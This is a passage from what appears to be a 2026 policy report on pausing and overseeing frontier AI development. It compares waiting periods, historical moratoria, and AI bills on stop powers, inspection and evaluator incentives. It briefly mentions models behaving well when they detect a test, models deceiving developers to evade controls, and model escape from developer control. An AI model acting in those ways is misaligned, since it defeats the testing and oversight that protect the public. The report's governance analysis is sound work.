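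Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Amodei calls an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident caused the delay. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the July break-ins had already forced OpenAI to stop training its models for a time. Companies can therefore slow down on their own, at least briefly.

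The proposed wait is closer to a quarantine than to a moratorium, because the developer may train the new model but must keep it away from one kind of work for a set time. NASA based its 21-day quarantine on how quickly most diseases cause symptoms. The equivalent for AI would be the time testers need to find dangerous behaviour, which is harder to estimate because a model may behave well when it detects a test.

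The wait would also slow progress by less than its length suggests. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the wait to a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

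A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each new model makes research *s* times as fast as the model before it, and the developer has to wait *W* days before using it. The old model needs *W* days to do work that the new one would have done in *W*/*s* days, so each wait costs

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If *s* is 1.5 and *W* is 60 days, the gain is 20 days per generation of models, or 120 days over six generations. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. With the same *s*, each wait would have to last about six months to gain one year over six generations.

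These figures depend on uncertain forecasts, and four months could still be valuable if developers used them to fix a serious fault. But in her study, Grace warns about delay for its own sake. She imagined a dangerous organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. The precautions would halve the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that outcome by only about a month.

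### The conditions of 1974

Few laboratories were doing recombinant DNA work when the moratorium began. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspected that the field's small size made a voluntary agreement easier. Similarly, only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models in 2026, but others are close behind. Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Chinese developers also publish capable models that anyone can download. If only the leaders paused, a developer outside the agreement might catch up within a few months.

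The biologists also had one main funder, NIH. Grace found that everyone observed the moratorium even though no funder enforced it, so NIH's money mattered more for the Guidelines that followed than for the moratorium. AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so no single funder could make them all obey a set of rules. Anthropic's share sale in November, for example, was the biggest initial public offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

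Controlling the supply of specialised chips may give governments a partial substitute for the power that NIH had through grants. Congress is considering bills to track Nvidia's AI chips abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips there for 18 months. But these bills are meant to hold back China, and would not slow an American company.

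The 1974 letter listed a few kinds of experiment, and a biologist could tell from the ingredients whether a planned one was on the list. The 2023 letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was much vaguer, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. California and New York instead define frontier models partly by the computing used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer can check that in advance, but the threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, then after two years a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations with about

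10²⁶ / 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

well below the threshold. Amodei prefers thresholds based on what models can do. These would not go out of date in the same way, but they bring back the problem of measuring abilities early enough.

The biologists had already planned a meeting for early 1975, so they knew roughly when the moratorium would end and what they had to settle by then. The 2023 letter called on developers to write shared safety protocols but did not set a meeting at which to agree on them. The superintelligence statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but no timetable, and does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

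Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about the dangers of later ones. The biologists' experience suggests that this standard is too strict. They used their moratorium to agree on barriers, without any decisive tests of the hazard, and the mouse experiments came years later. Developers and governments could have used a pause in 2023 to start building the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. According to the employees' letter, the world still lacked those tools three years later.

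### Whether a pause could hold

Axios describes AI developers as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. If that is right, a pause needs penalties as well as monitoring. But the companies' leaders have said they would slow down if everyone did. If they mean it, their main problem is trusting one another to slow down.

Suppose a company values a joint slowdown at 8, a race at 5, and slowing down alone at 0. If racing while its rivals slow down is worth 10, it should always race. If that is worth only 7, perhaps because the company fears an accident, it should slow down when the chance *p* that all its rivals will do so satisfies

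8*p* > 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*),

which means *p* must be above about 83%. With five rivals, each independently 95% likely to comply, the chance that all five do is only 77%. The company would race even though it prefers a joint slowdown and thinks each rival will probably keep its promise. Raising each rival's chance to 97% would be enough to change its decision.

Supporters of a verified slowdown want outside evaluators inside each company to confirm that it complies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thinks evaluators could check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Publication provided a similar check on the biologists, since a scientist who wanted credit for a forbidden experiment had to publish it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on thezvi, welcomes the idea of evaluators but reports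 that companies have not given them the full access they were promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

The companies also face a legal obstacle that the biologists did not, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged developers to coordinate anyway, but their encouragement does not exempt anyone from federal law.

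Hot Air objects that an American law would bind only American companies while Chinese developers continued. This is the strongest practical argument against a long national pause, but it is weaker against a short delay that would not use up the American lead. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The commentator thezvi believes the American lead is large enough to manage that danger, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

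Other critics think the plan would protect the companies proposing it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls it "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than start-ups. This concern is reasonable for compulsory audits and risk assessments, but it applies less well to the waiting period, which would mainly burden whichever company had just built a much stronger model and give its rivals time to catch up.

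Some safety researchers, including three quoted by Common Dreams, object that the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in it would prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could give companies a stamp of approval for continuing dangerously.

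Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company has promoted contained none of the strong measures in the essay. Amodei is asking for legislation, which the biologists at Asilomar hoped to avoid, so his sincerity is easier to check than theirs. Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

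## Outside oversight proposed for AI companies

Bullock's test could work because people drafting a bill have to settle questions that essay writers can leave open. Five of these questions mattered in the quarantine and laboratory cases: who can stop the work, who inspects it, who pays the inspector, what a violator loses, and whether staff can report problems safely.

### Rules already in force

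The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Act's approach derives from risk management in product safety law. The strictest duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a tenth of the usual American threshold. They must test for large-scale dangers, reduce them, protect the model's weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test a model itself, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and make it withdraw the model from the European market.

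No American law gives a regulator powers over AI comparable to those the EU AI Act gives the European Commission. But the Act mainly applies once a developer puts a model on the European market, so a company in California could use a dangerous model internally for months before the Commission had any authority over it.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, created a state board to oversee frontier models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has none of those three provisions. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents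 to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

California's definition of an incident also leaves out many breaches. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the California and New York laws generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thief had not yet hurt anyone. A similar rule in Houston would not have covered any of the torn gloves.

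The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, goes further than SB 53 on inspection but has no legal force. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

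The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the White House announced on 3 December for carrying out the accord. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set a common testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor.

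The federal government has already halted access to AI models without having any of these rules. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* gives the dates. Export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals. The Public Health Service similarly used laws about ships and foreign travellers to threaten NASA, but it did not carry out the threat.

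### Four bills

Members of Congress have since proposed powers designed for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the bills. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Anthropic's own draft became public on 16 October, when *Politico* reported that the company had been circulating it in Congress.

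| Measure | Who can stop a model | Who inspects | What a violator can lose | Who pays the inspector | Protection for staff who report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission, within the EU market | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission | EU whistleblower law |
| SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | No routine inspection | Up to $1 million per violation | Nobody | Yes, mainly for staff who work on the most serious risks |
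| White House accord (voluntary) | The company | An auditor the company chooses | Nothing in law | The company | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Private evaluators with a federal licence | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying a stop order | The company | None in the official summary |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by refusing approval | Independent verification organisations | Permission to release | — | — |
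| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | Government evaluators inside companies | Permission to release; damages to third parties | The government employs them | — |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Evaluators who certify themselves | Use of the model, if the judge suspends it | The company | Yes |

A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues do not cover. The FRONTIER Act details come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July version would have overridden stricter state laws, but Trahan's November revision would leave them in force.

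Supporters of outside oversight have mostly taken their precedents from other industries. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to hold federal charters like those of national banks, renewed every ten years, with a regulator funded by charter fees (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites social media as a case where Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points to the clinical trials that drug companies must run under FDA rules. The comparisons with Apollo, Pirbright and biosafety rules are this report's own.

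### Showing that a catastrophe is imminent

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Department of Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). No other federal agency could suspend a model.

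The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also objects that the draft would have the judge consider the harm a suspension might do to the developer, its users and the public, but does not mention the harm of leaving the model running (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

None of the historical containment regimes could have started under this imminent-danger standard. Nobody could have shown a judge that lunar microbes were an imminent danger in 1966, or that recombinant DNA was in 1974. A power to stop imminent catastrophes is useful once a model has started to attack computers, but much less useful against a danger that is only possible, because there may be no evidence until the damage occurs.

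The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the same limitation, since its stop orders require an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Secretary could issue an order on a preliminary finding and defend it at a hearing afterwards, which could save days or weeks in an emergency.

The MONITOR Act would reverse the burden by requiring approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the President's order of 2 June expressly rules out compulsory licensing. A rival bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have the National Security Agency review models for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A shortage of reviewers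 would therefore let models out before their review was complete, rather than delaying them as it would under the MONITOR Act.

Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control over a company's internal work. Government evaluators would test models before companies use them internally and before they release them. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require enough human oversight to prevent fully automated AI research.

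Testing before internal use is important because OpenAI's July breach began during an internal evaluation, with an unreleased model. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But the bill covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). These limits suggest that the bill would not have covered the breach.

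The penalty for ignoring a stop order also needs to be larger than the profit from ignoring it. A model that earns a tenth of a company's $50 billion annual revenue brings in about $13.7 million a day, while the FRONTIER Act's maximum civil penalty for defying an order is $10 million a day. The model's running costs would narrow the gap, and the threat of criminal charges for wilful violations would probably worry executives more than the fine.

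### Who pays the evaluator

The White House accord, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would all have companies hire their own evaluators. Anthropic's draft would forbid tying an evaluator's pay to its findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That would stop a company from paying more for favorable findings, but the evaluator would still want the company to hire it again.

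Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a client and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 50%, it costs the evaluator

0.4 × $25 million = $10 million

in expected income, even though the fee for the report itself never changes. Bullock warns that evaluators who certify themselves will compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

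The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by licensing evaluators and setting rules on conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether the evaluators were still independent of the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace* connects this provision with lessons from finance. An annual report could reveal that evaluators had become too lenient, though probably not before they had approved some models. It would be simpler for the regulator to assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, so that a company could not dismiss a strict one.

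Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on a client for their income, but AI companies pay far more than the government does for the skills these evaluators would need. Some of the studies that Hatz reviews propose that private auditors check a company's management and security while a public body handles the tests most important for safety.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

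Inspectors rely on staff to point out what a company has not volunteered. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

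The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

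Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A researcher can mishandle confidential information while raising a real safety concern, and a company can enforce a legitimate policy more strictly against people who embarrass it. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

California's SB 53 may not do much for AI company staff who give information to private evaluators such as METR. It protects covered employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, but private evaluators are not on that list. If Congress makes private evaluators the main inspectors, it could close this gap by protecting staff who give them information, within agreed rules for trade secrets. Staff would also have less to gain by speaking up than a laboratory technician covered by the July 2026 research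 policy, who might earn a reward.

### Old levers and new ones

AI companies have no common research funder like NIH, and government purchasing is a poor substitute for one. According to Hatheway, nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, and nearly 70% of new AI PhD graduates go straight into the private sector. The Pentagon banned Anthropic in February 2026, but the company still held its record share sale in November.

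Controlling specialised chips is more promising. Some of the studies in Hatz liken the chips to the uranium needed for a nuclear weapon, because they are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does little once somebody has released or stolen a trained model.

Recent US enforcement of chip restrictions has been weak. American officials had investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for months on suspicion of smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case moved from the Department of Commerce to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers made contact, and that Commerce restricted sales to Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.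 Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that Commerce addressed in an interim rule on 16 November.

The small number of leading developers also makes oversight easier. Unlike high-containment laboratories, these companies are easy to count, and only six signed the White House accord. Putting ten government evaluators in each would take 60 people, which is few for a federal agency. This advantage will shrink if smaller companies learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

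The EU's main leverage over AI developers is access to its large market, since a developer that refuses to comply can lose European customers. This leverage works best against companies that depend on sales. A laboratory with no product and investors willing to wait for returns would have little to lose in Europe. It could also avoid the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties, which apply only above certain levels of revenue.

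### The case against strong outside control

OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Opponents of licensing distrust such support because a licensing requirement can keep new competitors out of the market. The July FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem because it would require an outside evaluator only for companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. This would exempt start-ups, but it would also let a smaller company with a dangerous model avoid continuous inspection.

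Capture can also happen inside the regulator. Three of the bills would put the new AI regulator in the Department of Commerce, which exists largely to help American business. Britain's agriculture department had a similar conflict of interest at Pirbright. Megaspeed's case makes it harder to defend choosing Commerce, though it does not prove that the department favoured Nvidia. A separate agency would have less reason to protect sales but would take longer to set up.

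A president could also misuse the power to stop a model. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, Bullock suggests that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company they dislike. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after the Pentagon ban and the June suspension. This risk is a good argument for a prompt hearing with the burden of proof on the government, which the FRONTIER Act provides, but it does not justify making the government wait for a judge while a model is doing damage.

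Agencies are often slow as well. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although its emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If training efficiency triples every year, developers will get about five times as much from the same computing power after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would give its new regulator 180 days to write three sets of rules. Yet *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the regulator's post in a single line among its definitions. Divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain, even with Democratic majorities in both chambers from January, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

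Delay also has a price for the public. Suppose a new model is worth $1 billion a month more to its users than the old one, and a licensing review takes a month and catches half of all dangerous models. If *p* is the chance that the model would cause a disaster and *D* is the damage, the review is worth its cost when

0.5 × *p* × *D* > $1 billion.

The review would always cost more than it saved if the disaster it prevented cost $1 billion, the minimum in several of these laws and bills. For a $1 trillion disaster, the review would be worthwhile if *p* were above 0.2%. The case for licensing therefore depends on very large disasters, and on how well the tests detect the models that might cause them.

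The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it gives little indication of the cost of reviewing a few frontier models a year.
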